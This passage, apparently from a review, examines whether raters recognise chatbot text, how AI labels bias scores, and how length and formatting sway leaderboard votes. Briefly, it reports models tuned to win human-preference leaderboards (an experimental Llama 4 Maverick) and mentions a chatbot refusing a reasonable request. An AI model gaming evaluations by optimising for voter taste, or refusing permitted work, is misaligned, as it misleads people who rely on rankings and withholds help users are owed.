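Thirty-two students mentioned the structure of the text, a category that included length, and many took a long answer as a sign of AI. The AI answers averaged 71 words and the human ones 58, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. With only ten texts of each kind, though, a test could easily miss a real difference of that size, so length may still have been informative. But it did mislead the students, whose odds of correctly identifying a human answer fell by about 6% for each extra word. Lebrun and colleagues suspect that the students gave length too much weight.

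The human answers were easier to read than the AI answers, averaging 80 on the Flesch scale compared with 39 (higher scores mean easier text). Some students said that hard-to-read text seemed like AI, so they had noticed at least one useful cue. But the researchers had left the rewording tool's reading level set to "University", so the gap may be due more to the tool than to ChatGPT.

The weaker annotators in Russell and colleagues' study used unreliable rules. They treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the strong annotators looked for words that chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". The weaker annotators also took neutral writing as a sign of AI, which is a poor rule for newspaper articles, and thought that people wrote more grammatically than chatbots.

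The strong annotators also misjudged some cues. The one who missed the hardest batch took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, but o1-pro often used both. When the strong annotators mistook human writing for chatbot text, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because a journalist had used a word like "delve". They also overlooked some excellent cues. Only one of the five annotators noticed that about two thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contained someone called Emily or Sarah.

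Raters will also pick a "human" text when there isn't one. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, showed 251 judges pairs of opinion pieces and asked which one a person had written. Both writers in each pair had used a chatbot, and most writers had pasted in its text almost unchanged. The only difference was that one writer in each pair had received a warning about AI detection software. The judges chose the warned writer's piece 54% of the time, although Tabach found no measurable difference between the two sets of texts.

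A few texts that happened to sound human could have produced the whole effect Tabach found. There were only 41 texts, and the significance test treated almost 2,000 judgments of them as independent. The effect is therefore not good evidence that people sense something software can't measure.

### Did recognition lower the scores, or did poor answers give the source away?

The Hannover raters recognised and disliked nearly every ChatGPT answer. They may have spotted the chatbot from its style and then marked its answers down, a possibility the researchers mention along with evidence that people distrust medical advice labelled as AI. Alternatively, the raters may have thought the answers were bad and concluded that no colleague could have written them.

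Some of the answers contained errors that anyone who works in a hospital would notice. One described tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative, and another described Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have had to compare the scores of ChatGPT answers that raters recognised with the scores of those they didn't. Only one ChatGPT answer went unrecognised across 210 judgments, so the effect of recognition on the scores can't be estimated.

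The raters reported factual errors in 33% to 56% of ChatGPT's answers, depending on the rater, yet they recognised practically all of the answers as ChatGPT's. Something besides errors must therefore have revealed many of them, and length is the obvious candidate. Recognition didn't lower every score, since the doctor with four years' experience recognised all 70 chatbot answers and still gave their language a median of 5 out of 5, the same as the physicians'. These results don't show how much of the gap in quality, a median of 5 against 2, came from knowing the source. That knowledge could also have affected the error counts.

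In Moore and colleagues' pilot, the rater identified the chatbot's answer four times out of five, yet gave the chatbot the highest average score, 4.6 out of 5, compared with 3.9 to 4.3 for the clinicians. Recognition therefore doesn't always go with low scores. The rater might have scored the chatbot even higher without recognising it, or might have scored it leniently because they recognised it. Testing how recognition affects scores requires an experiment that changes what raters believe about the source while keeping the text the same.

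### Current models

Most of the chatbot text in these studies came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so the recognition rates may not apply to models from late 2026. Some of the old cues are gone from newer models, such as the em dash from GPT-5.4, but raters have also had more time to get used to chatbots.

Machines, at least, can still identify the source of newer text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models a single document, without any training or examples, and asked who had written it. On a sample of 860 documents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified all of the fully human texts and 96.5% of the fully AI ones. Models could often name the developer too. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the stories, news articles and opinion pieces generated by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The documents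 in the human-or-AI test averaged about 750 words, so a 50-word reply to a patient might be harder to identify.

None of this shows that a person could do the same by reading. But a rater working at home could paste an answer into a chatbot and ask who wrote it. When one of the essay graders tried detection software, all seven guesses were wrong. With the models that Desai and colleagues tested, that grader would probably have got most of them right.

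## How does a belief about the source change the score?

To measure attribution bias, researchers show people the same text and layout under different labels, telling some readers that a doctor wrote it and others that a chatbot did. If the labels are assigned at random, any real difference in the average scores comes from the label. In most of these experiments, people score a text lower when they think an AI wrote it. The penalty is usually modest, and in some experiments there isn't one.

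### The Reddit answers under false labels

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, reused answers that Ayers and colleagues had collected from Reddit and ChatGPT, for 65 of the 195 questions, chosen at random. They asked American adults, recruited online, to imagine being the patient and read one question with either ChatGPT's or the physician's answer. They told some participants correctly who had written the answer and named the wrong source to others. The participants then rated the answer on five scales, each from 1 to 5.

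| Rating | ChatGPT's answer, "physician" label | ChatGPT's answer, "chatbot" label | Shift | Physician's answer, "physician" label | Physician's answer, "chatbot" label | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 3.65 | 3.30 | −0.35 | 2.58 | 2.33 | −0.25 |
| Quality | 4.19 | 3.94 | −0.25 | 3.22 | 3.10 | −0.12 |
| Trust | 3.94 | 3.58 | −0.36 | 3.12 | 2.76 | −0.36 |
| Would like a doctor to reply this way | 3.86 | 3.45 | −0.41 | 2.79 | 2.60 | −0.19 |
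| How good the answer was | 4.05 | 3.66 | −0.39 | 2.95 | 2.78 | −0.17 |

The "chatbot" label lowered every rating, but the text had a larger effect. Under the same label, ChatGPT's answers scored about a point higher for empathy than the physicians' answers, while changing the label shifted empathy scores by at most about a third of a point. With truthful labels, ChatGPT still scored higher, 3.30 to 2.58. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, calls the pattern "two dueling effects": people rate AI's wording as more empathic than human wording, but rate a text as less empathic when they think AI wrote it.

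These shifts may be slightly larger than they would be among raters in general. Ruben and colleagues kept only 1,454 of their 2,484 recruits, dropping anyone who failed an attention check, misremembered the stated author or couldn't summarise the patient's question. People who barely notice a label probably react to it less. The final groups were also uneven, with 978 participants who saw the "physician" label and 476 who saw the "chatbot" label. If the checks removed more people from the "chatbot" groups, the two sets of remaining participants may have differed in more than the label.

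### Compassion, literary style and emotional support

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared blinded raters with raters who saw each reply correctly labeled as AI or human. The raters read ten short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person. In one experiment, with 197 raters, members of the public selected for their compassionate writing wrote the human replies. In another, with 247 raters, trained crisis-line volunteers wrote them.

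Without labels, GPT-4 led the selected members of the public by 0.65 points on a five-point compassion scale and the crisis-line volunteers by 0.83. Labels cut these leads by more than half, to 0.27 and 0.38. Raters still preferred GPT-4's reply more often than not, but labels lowered the rate from 68% to 57% in the first experiment and from 74% to 62% in the second. Because the labels were always truthful, the change in the gap alone doesn't show how much GPT-4's scores fell and how much the human scores rose.

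Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, added a condition with swapped labels. The human texts were 30 passages in English translation from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one story in 99 styles. GPT-4 rewrote the story in the same 30 styles. Each of 556 participants saw five pairs and chose from each pair the passage that better matched a style such as Cockney or science fiction.

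Participants chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% when it carried the human label. Its share was therefore 13.7 percentage points higher with the human label than with the correct one. Respect for a famous author may explain some of this difference, since the human label named Queneau and the translator. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with plainer labels, but only with language models as judges.

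The largest set of experiments tested replies to people's own troubles. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited a minute while, supposedly, either an AI or another participant wrote back. Everyone received a reply from an AI. Those who thought a person had written it rated it as more empathic, by 0.34 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread, so this unit allows comparisons between different scales.)

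Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated that study with a newer model and 272 participants and found a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. The penalty therefore doesn't seem specific to GPT-4, which wrote the original replies.

Rubin and colleagues also found that some participants suspected, without prompting, that AI had helped write a reply presented as human. The more they suspected this, the less empathic they found the reply, which is close to what happens in a blinded comparison. Zhao's smaller sample showed a pattern in the same direction, but it wasn't statistically significant. The suspicions weren't randomly assigned, however, so a disappointing reply may have caused them.

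### When there is no penalty

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two stories of about 200 words. Each participant read one story, credited to a named human author, to Claude or to no one. Among the 254 participants in the analysis, average ratings on a seven-point scale were 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with none. The differences weren't statistically significant, but the study was too small to detect a slight penalty reliably.

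The label did change how long readers thought the story took to write, with typical guesses of 148 minutes for the supposed human and 6 for Claude. Readers who imagined more effort enjoyed the story more, which would favor the human label, but the label's effect on recommendations depended on readers' opinion of AI. Those with a low opinion were more willing to recommend the story under a human name, while among enthusiasts this difference disappeared.

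Raters' attitudes toward chatbots matter a great deal in a small panel. Among several hundred raters, enthusiasts and sceptics may roughly cancel out. The Hannover study had only three raters, and a panel of three doctors could easily consist entirely of people who dislike chatbots.

The effect of a belief about the source also depends on what the researcher measures. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that policy messages were about equally persuasive whether readers thought they came from an expert AI model or a policy expert, or saw no label. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that labels lowered perceived accuracy but had limited broader effects. An AI label could therefore lower a message's accuracy rating without making it less persuasive.

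According to MIT Sloan, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, found that people favoured AI when they thought it was more capable than a person and the task didn't need a personal touch, as in predicting sales. Co-author Jackson Lu explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that both conditions have to hold, and that people otherwise tend to prefer a human.

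This account fits much of the evidence on text. Rubin and colleagues had an AI write replies that emphasised understanding, sharing or caring about the person's feelings. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, labelling a reply as human or AI made almost no difference to how people rated replies that showed understanding, but replies that expressed shared feeling or care were rated higher when labelled human. A chatbot that explains a drug's side effects would then lose less when raters recognise it than one that consoles a patient. It might even gain if raters think chatbots know more pharmacology than doctors.

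On average, people still respond less favorably to a product or text when it is labeled as AI-generated. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants in consumer research and found an average penalty of 0.21 standard deviations, which varied strongly with context and was changing rapidly. This average is a reasonable starting guess for the direction of the bias, but it can't replace measuring the bias on the texts and raters being studied.

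Blinded comparisons may also provoke more suspicion than some labelling experiments. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues labelled human-written Airbnb profiles as written by a person or an AI. The AI label lowered trust only when readers believed the profiles were a mixture of both. Raters who know that a study compares doctors with a chatbot also expect a mixture.

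### How large is the error in the gap?

A penalty for chatbot text doesn't necessarily distort a comparison. If raters apply it equally often to both sides, it cancels out.

Suppose raters believe that a share *a* of the chatbot answers and a share *h* of the human answers came from a chatbot. Let *d* be the number of points this belief adds to an answer's score, so a negative *d* is a penalty.

The chatbot's average score then moves by *a* × *d*, and the human average moves by *h* × *d*. Subtracting one from the other gives the error in the measured gap, chatbot minus human:

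error = *ad* − *hd* = *d*(*a* − *h*)

Suppose raters recognise 90% of the chatbot's answers, mistake 10% of the human answers for a chatbot's, and take off half a point whenever they think they are reading a chatbot. The chatbot's average falls by 0.45 points and the human average by 0.05, so the chatbot would score 0.4 points lower than an equally good human source (−0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = −0.4).

Now suppose raters can't tell the texts apart and call half of each kind a chatbot's, so that *a* = *h* = 0.5. Both averages fall by 0.25, so the error in the gap between the two sources is zero. Each average is still wrong, which matters if the researcher wants to know whether the chatbot reached a fixed standard, such as 4 out of 5.

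The formula helps with the objection that Ayers and colleagues' raters must have recognised ChatGPT. On their scales, ChatGPT led by 1.50 points for empathy. If the raters recognised every answer and reacted as Ruben and colleagues' participants did, ChatGPT lost about 0.35 points, and its lead would otherwise have been about 1.85. Recognition would have hidden part of the lead. It could have created the lead only if the raters, who were health professionals, gave a large bonus to anything they thought a chatbot had written. (The formula leaves out any format preference they had.)

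The formula gives only a rough idea about the three-point gap in quality in Hannover, because it applies to averages and those scores were medians. But a shift like the ones Ruben and colleagues measured for quality would explain little of that gap. A specialist might mark a chatbot down much more than a member of the public does, but most of the gap seems more likely to have come from the answers themselves.

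The formula also gives a minimum size for the penalty in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments. Truthful labels make *a* equal to 1 and *h* equal to 0, so the labelled gap includes the whole of *d*. In the first experiment, the gap shrank by 0.38 points when labels appeared. If the blinded raters could not tell the replies apart, *d* was −0.38. If they partly recognised GPT-4, the blinded scores already included some of the penalty, so the full penalty must have been larger. For example, if *a* − *h* was 0.5, *d* would have been −0.76.

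### Does the shift stay constant?

The formula assumes that *d* is the same for every text. Ruben and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because the label's effect didn't differ significantly between ChatGPT's answers and the physicians'. But on four of the five scales, the label lowered the ratings of ChatGPT's answers more. Taken at face value, the shifts in how much participants would like such a reply were −0.41 for ChatGPT's answers and −0.19 for the physicians'. If raters attributed half of each kind to a chatbot, the gap between the two kinds would be off by about −0.11, while the formula with a single *d* gives zero.

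Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, found a clearer exception. They asked 505 people to rate the logic of comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. Each participant saw only one source label, which appeared on every comment. The label made little difference to the ratings of sound comments, but fallacious comments averaged 3.35 out of 5 under the human label and 2.53 under the AI label.

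Participants who saw no label gave the fallacious comments 2.40, close to the score under the AI label. So the human label seems to have made readers more lenient, while the AI label seems to have had little effect. Participants who saw "written by human" or "written by human with AI assistance" also finished about three minutes sooner, so they may have read less carefully.

Suppose a study compares a chatbot whose reasoning is sound with people whose reasoning is often poor, and raters call half the texts on each side AI. Going by Nahar and colleagues' figures for fallacious comments, the poor human texts would lose 0.41 points on average and the chatbot's would lose nothing. The chatbot's lead would then grow even though raters suspected both sides equally. This case is extreme, but it shows why *a* = *h* doesn't guarantee a correct gap.

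People don't always relax their standards for a human author, however. One of Haverals and Martin's styles was a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter. GPT-4 was supposed to avoid "e" but used it nine times. Participants chose its version 12 times out of 31 when it was labeled as AI and 6 times out of 33 when it was labeled as human. With so few people, the difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the human label excused the mistake, which is easier to spot than a bad argument.

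The shift in scores and the recognition of AI text may also vary between questions in the same study. In *Perceptions of artificial intelligence system's aptitude to judge morality and competence*, Oliveira, Brands and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people in three small studies how likely it was that AI had written short impressions of someone's behaviour. Participants tended to attribute comments about competence to AI more readily than comments about morality, although in the largest study this held only for good behaviour. The texts' true source didn't explain the difference.

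Suppose half the questions have *a* − *h* = 0.8 and *d* = −0.6, while the other half have *a* − *h* = 0.2 and no penalty. The actual error averages −0.24. Averaging recognition and the penalty separately, then multiplying the two averages, would give −0.15. Calculating the error for each type of question and then averaging the results is safer.

### Does quality change the belief?

The other assumption, that a reply's quality doesn't affect what raters believe about its source, will often be wrong. The Hannover raters may have recognised some of ChatGPT's answers by their errors, and a rater who is moved by a reply may conclude that a person wrote it.

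In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems and then guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one. Poets such as Shakespeare and Dickinson wrote five of the poems, and ChatGPT wrote the other five. For each extra point participants gave a poem on a seven-point scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess that a person had written it. The pattern was just as strong for ChatGPT's poems, which participants rated higher on average than the poets' work.

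Other participants in the experiment saw labels. Those who believed that named poets had written the poems rated them 0.81 points higher than those who believed an AI had. Participants without labels rated poems they took for human 0.89 points higher than poems they took for AI. The two gaps are similar, but some or all of the second could arise because liking a poem led participants to believe that a person wrote it. Chen and colleagues say their data can't separate this from an effect of belief on the score.

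This makes it risky to estimate *d* by comparing the answers that raters recognised with the ones they didn't. If raters don't care who wrote an answer but assume that bad answers come from chatbots, the true *d* is zero, yet the answers they call a chatbot's will have lower scores. A researcher who mistook that difference for a penalty and corrected for it would erase part of a real gap in quality.

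If *d* is constant and comes from a separate label-swapping experiment, the averages still move by *ad* and *hd* when answer quality affects raters' beliefs. But the researcher can then no longer attribute *a* − *h* to formatting or other tells alone, because bad answers would reveal the chatbot even in plain text.

### Loyalty to a brand

When every answer comes from a chatbot, a general dislike of AI affects all of them and mostly cancels out, but opinions about particular companies don't. Someone who pays for Claude may want it to win, and someone who has recently had trouble with Gemini may vote against any answer that looks like Gemini's.

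The same formula applies if *a* and *h* stand for the shares of two models' answers that raters attribute to a particular brand. If raters add 0.3 points to anything they think is ChatGPT's, and attribute 60% of one model's answers and 20% of another's to ChatGPT, the first model gains 0.12 points on the second, even if neither is ChatGPT. If people mistake Grok's answers for ChatGPT's, as Sun and colleagues' classifier did, Grok would get some votes from raters who favor ChatGPT.

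In a side-by-side vote, brand loyalty probably matters most when the answers are about equally good. Few people would choose an obviously wrong answer because they like the company behind it, but many votes are between two decent answers, and a slight brand preference could decide those.

There is little direct evidence of how strongly people react to brands in blinded comparisons. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports an experiment that swapped brand labels, but the judges were ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rather than people. With truthful labels, Gemini preferred its own answers 11.32% of the time. When the same answers were labeled as Claude's, the figure rose to 51.35%. In another comparison, a score for Claude's answers fell from 60% when they were labeled as Claude's to 18.48% when they were labeled as Gemini's.

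Those swings are a poor guide to human voters. Haverals and Martin found that human and AI labels shifted the judgments of 13 language models by 34.3 percentage points, two and a half times as much as they shifted people's. Nahar and colleagues found the reverse, with labels that strongly affected people barely affecting three models. The brand experiment shows that a company's name can change a verdict on identical text, but it is unknown whether people would move by two points or forty. Anyone who can recognise a model's answers can also deliberately vote for or against it on public leaderboards.

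## Do raters reward the formatting itself, and can statistics remove the effect?

A rater who has no opinion about chatbots may still like bold headings. Much of the evidence for this preference comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between two chatbots without seeing their names. Longer answers tend to win, and heavily formatted ones also have an advantage, though a smaller one. Statisticians can estimate how much of a model's score is associated with length and formatting and subtract it. But the votes don't show whether people liked the formatting, found it useful or recognised the chatbot behind it, and the subtraction may also remove some credit for real quality.

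### How votes become scores

Voting on Chatbot Arena works as it does on the French site Compar:IA, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024). The platform began in 2023 within the research group LMSYS, became a company called LMArena, and is now called Arena.

A plain win percentage would flatter a model that had mostly met weak opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors from paired contests. It gives each chatbot a strength, and the chance that chatbot A beats chatbot B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

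P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = strength of A − strength of B

If the two chatbots are equally strong, x is zero and each wins half the time. If A's strength is higher by 1, A wins about 73% of the time.

An ordinary logistic regression estimates the chatbots' strengths. Each vote is one row of data, with a column for every chatbot on the site. The chatbot on the left gets 1, the chatbot on the right gets −1, and all the others get 0. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand chatbot won. The regression finds the strengths that make the actual votes most likely.

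Leaderboards usually rescale these strengths to make them easier to read. On the scale that Zilinskas and colleagues used for Compar:IA, the average model has 1,000 points, and a model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning.

### Adding style to the regression

In 2024 people were puzzled that the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high on Chatbot Arena and Claude so low. LMSYS's August blog post *Does style matter?* offered an explanation and introduced style control, which adds four features of each answer to the regression: its length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the number of Markdown headings, bold passages and lists it contains.

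For each feature, they measured the relative difference between the two answers:

(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33. The gap is 20 tokens both times, but a reader would only notice the second. The researchers then standardised these differences, so that one unit is one standard deviation, and gave each feature its own coefficient:

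x = strength of A − strength of B + (length coefficient × length difference) + the same for headings, bold type and lists

The regression can separate length from strength because the same two chatbots are compared many times and the difference in length between their answers varies. If chatbot A wins more often when its answer is unusually long, length gets a positive coefficient. A's estimated strength then reflects how well it does after adjusting for length.

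The researchers ran the regression with all four features, with Markdown alone and with length alone.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | n/a | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | n/a | n/a | n/a |

Suppose two equally strong chatbots, A and B, answer a question with the same amount of Markdown, but A's answer is one unit longer. Then x is 0.249, and A's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.249)), or about 56%. If the answers were equally long, one more unit of lists would give A only a 50.8% chance, and one more unit of bold type would give it 50.5%.

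These small figures for Markdown depend on what else is in the regression. Leaving out length more than triples the coefficient for lists, probably because longer answers tend to contain more lists, so the coefficient then includes some of voters' preference for length. None of the coefficients measures a feature's effect on its own.

### What happened to the rankings

When the regression included all four features, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Grok-2-mini fell furthest among the models near the top, from 6th to 18th. A version of GPT-4o stayed in first place. These models are now long out of date, but the changes show how much a leaderboard can depend on the adjustment.

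Adjusting for Markdown alone moved Claude 3 Opus up to 8th, while adjusting for length alone moved it only to 14th. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that many answers from a slightly later Claude model contained no bold type or headings.

In a forerunner to style control, Dubois and colleagues used a regression to estimate which answer a language-model judge would have preferred if both had been the same length. This adjustment raised the correlation between the judge's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98.

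Liu (2026) tried to predict the winners of about 98,000 Arena battles from 11 features of length, layout and tone, with no information about what the answers said. The AUROC was 65.6, where guessing gives 50. It fell to 58.5 when the two models had nearly equal win rates, but knowing which models were competing was even less useful, at 53. Liu concludes that "formatting decides the winner" when models are evenly matched, which is too strong a claim for a score of 58.5. Also, when two models are equally good on average, one may still write the better answer to a particular question, and that answer may also be the longer or better organised one.

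### Emojis and a cheerful tone

Style control initially did not account for emojis. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added controls for the number of emojis and the answer's tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, sorted tone into five categories from very negative to very positive. LMArena also ran the regression without the controls for length and Markdown.

| Feature | Coefficient, all features | Coefficient, emojis and tone only |
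|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | n/a |
| Headings | 0.0290 | n/a |
| Lists | 0.0201 | n/a |
| Bold type | 0.0135 | n/a |
| Number of emojis | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

The emoji coefficient is practically zero. One more unit of emojis would lower a response's chance of winning from 50% to 49.9%, and since LMArena gives no margins of error, even the direction of the effect could be noise. Voters do seem to have liked a cheerful tone, since very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time before any adjustment.

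Voters may care about emojis even if the emoji coefficient is near zero. LMArena's example of a very positive answer, about James Dean's dog, contains six of them. If emojis made Gemini more likely to label an answer as very positive, and voters liked the enthusiasm, the regression would attribute some of the emojis' effect to tone. The run without length and Markdown doesn't rule this out, because it still included tone. The coefficient could also be near zero because some voters like emojis and others dislike them, so the effects cancel out.

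Zilinskas and colleagues counted emojis in the French votes but didn't adjust for tone. They found that one standard deviation more emojis was associated with 3.5% higher odds of winning, which would turn an even chance into about 51%. The increase was 11.5% for writing tasks and about zero for requests for advice. The French and Arena figures aren't directly comparable, because the feature scaling, voters and models all differed. Still, both suggest that emojis have little effect, on average, on votes between chatbots. They provide almost no evidence about comparisons between a chatbot and a doctor, where an emoji's main effect could be to reveal the chatbot.

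Tone is also hard to separate from quality. LMArena's example of a negative answer lectures the user about the wording of a riddle and then gets the riddle wrong. Its example of a very negative answer bluntly rejects a nonsense question about moving Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge, which is the right response. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some were correct and merely curt.

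Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in rank when LMArena adjusted for tone and emojis as well as style. LMArena complained that Meta hadn't made it clear enough that this Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Developers can train models to produce what voters like, so an adjusted ranking is worth publishing even if nobody knows exactly what the adjustment removes.

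### The same method on two other leaderboards

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a leaderboard inside a chat application that people use for ordinary conversations. The application occasionally offers users two unlabelled answers to compare, one of them from the model they were already talking to. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users could also call both answers good or both bad, so the remaining results weren't all losses. These are raw figures, so some of the difference may arise because stronger models write more.

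Scale AI's regression adjusts for length, the number of Markdown elements and loading time. Users tended to prefer answers that were longer, more heavily formatted and slower to arrive. Scale AI suspects that users took the delay as a sign of careful thought. Loading time could also help users identify the type of model even after the text is cleaned, since a slow answer suggests a model that "thinks" before it writes.

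When Scale AI adjusted its rankings for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 1st to 4th, but adjusting for Markdown left it in 1st. The Markdown adjustment raised OpenAI's o3 from 9th to 5th. The model didn't consistently use Markdown through the developer interface, and Scale AI hadn't asked it to, so part of its low rank probably came from the test setup. Correcting for that is much easier to defend than correcting for a model's habit of writing thorough answers.

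The scores on Scale AI's leaderboard help explain how modest coefficients can reshuffle a ranking. Arena's length coefficient of 0.249 is worth about 43 points on a scale where 400 points means ten-to-one odds. On Scale AI's leaderboard, with its adjustments applied, 42 points separated a model tied for 3rd place from one tied for 8th.

In the French votes, bold type had the strongest association with winning of any formatting feature. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for the model and the other formatting, one standard deviation more bold type was associated with 19.0% higher odds of winning. When they also adjusted for length and measures of language such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.0%, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to about 53%. The figure for length was 8.3%. Arena's researchers had found length far more important than any Markdown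 feature, but the two sites' scales differ too much to tell whether French voters have different preferences.

The French leaderboard applies style control by default. On 27 July 2026, turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. This change doesn't independently confirm that the adjustment works, even if readers find the new ranking more believable because they expected GPT-5.3 to be the better model. As Zilinskas and colleagues point out, that expectation comes from prior beliefs and other tests.

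### Experiments that change the answer

The votes alone can't show that formatting causes the wins. That takes pairs of answers that differ only in format.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, made such pairs by taking chatbot answers that contained a feature, such as bold type or emojis, and removing only that feature. They produced 200 pairs for each feature. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type 89.5% of the time and the version with emojis 86.75% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. But another automated judge chose the emoji version only 15% of the time. No people judged these pairs.

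The paper's evidence about people comes from 49,865 votes on Chatbot Arena. The winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. Zhang and colleagues report that people also preferred bold type, lists and exclamation marks, though usually less strongly than GPT-4 did. They found no human preference for emojis or links, which GPT-4 did prefer. The paper's abstract contradicts this finding by including human evaluators among the judges with "strong biases" towards emojis and links.

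In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) used human raters and varied length and accuracy separately. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, then edited the answers where necessary. Half of the versions were about 100 words and half about 50. Some were correct, while others contained factual errors or language mistakes. The major errors were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

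Crowd workers compared all 5,280 pairings, and 20 people with at least a master's degree compared a sample of 200. The scores are Elo ratings on the same 400-point scale as the leaderboards.

| Version | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

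The crowd workers rated long answers with major errors 55 points above short correct ones, which implies winning about 58% of direct comparisons. The experts reversed the order, putting the short correct answers ahead by 137 points. A liking for length can therefore outweigh accuracy when raters don't check the facts carefully. But the experts also preferred long correct answers to short correct ones, by 133 points, compared with the crowd's 121. They may have been right to, because an answer of 100 words has room for advice that one of 50 words leaves out. (The experts' ratings are also rough, since some versions appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons.)

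Wu and Aji asked raters to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This made GPT-4 a better judge of accuracy but did not significantly improve the crowd workers' judgments. Telling raters to ignore presentation when they judge accuracy may not be enough if they can't, or won't, check the facts.

*Mind the Style* (2026) compared people's reactions to a friendly chatbot and a direct one. The friendly version averaged 3.79 for preference and the direct one 3.94, but neither preference nor helpfulness ratings differed statistically significantly. Voters on Arena seemed to like a positive tone, but they saw the two answers together, which may have made the difference in tone more noticeable, and the cheerful answers may have been better in other ways. *Mind the Style* didn't test headings, bold type or lists.

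LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and Markdown. Two years later, Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment.

### Does the adjustment remove real quality?

Style control treats length as an unfair advantage, even when an answer is longer because it is better. If a chatbot refuses a reasonable request in one sentence and its rival answers it in ten, voters will choose the rival for answering, but the regression may attribute the win to length. LMSYS gives the example of a model that explains its reasoning step by step, which can make the answer both longer and more likely to be right.

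If two chatbots' answers always differ by one unit of length and the wordier chatbot wins 56% of the votes, style control with the 2024 length coefficient will rate them as equals. That adjustment is fair if the extra words were padding, but it erases a real advantage if they described side effects that the other chatbot omitted. In the second case, length is a mediator rather than a confound, and collecting more votes will not show which case applies.

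One way to check the adjustment is to see whether it brings the ranking closer to tests that don't depend on anyone's taste. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the French rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, for the 38 models that appeared in both. The raw ranking's correlation with the index was 0.72. Adjusting for formatting lowered it to 0.70, and adjusting for length and language as well lowered it to 0.64. The formatting adjustment also lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks they used, although each of those differences could have been due to chance. The 38 models didn't include GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which had the most striking moves on the live site.

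If style control mainly removed superficial charm, the adjusted ranking should have agreed better with benchmarks of ability, and there is no sign that it did. These results don't prove that style control makes rankings worse, because the benchmarks measure things like science and coding, and an ordinary user may care about something else.

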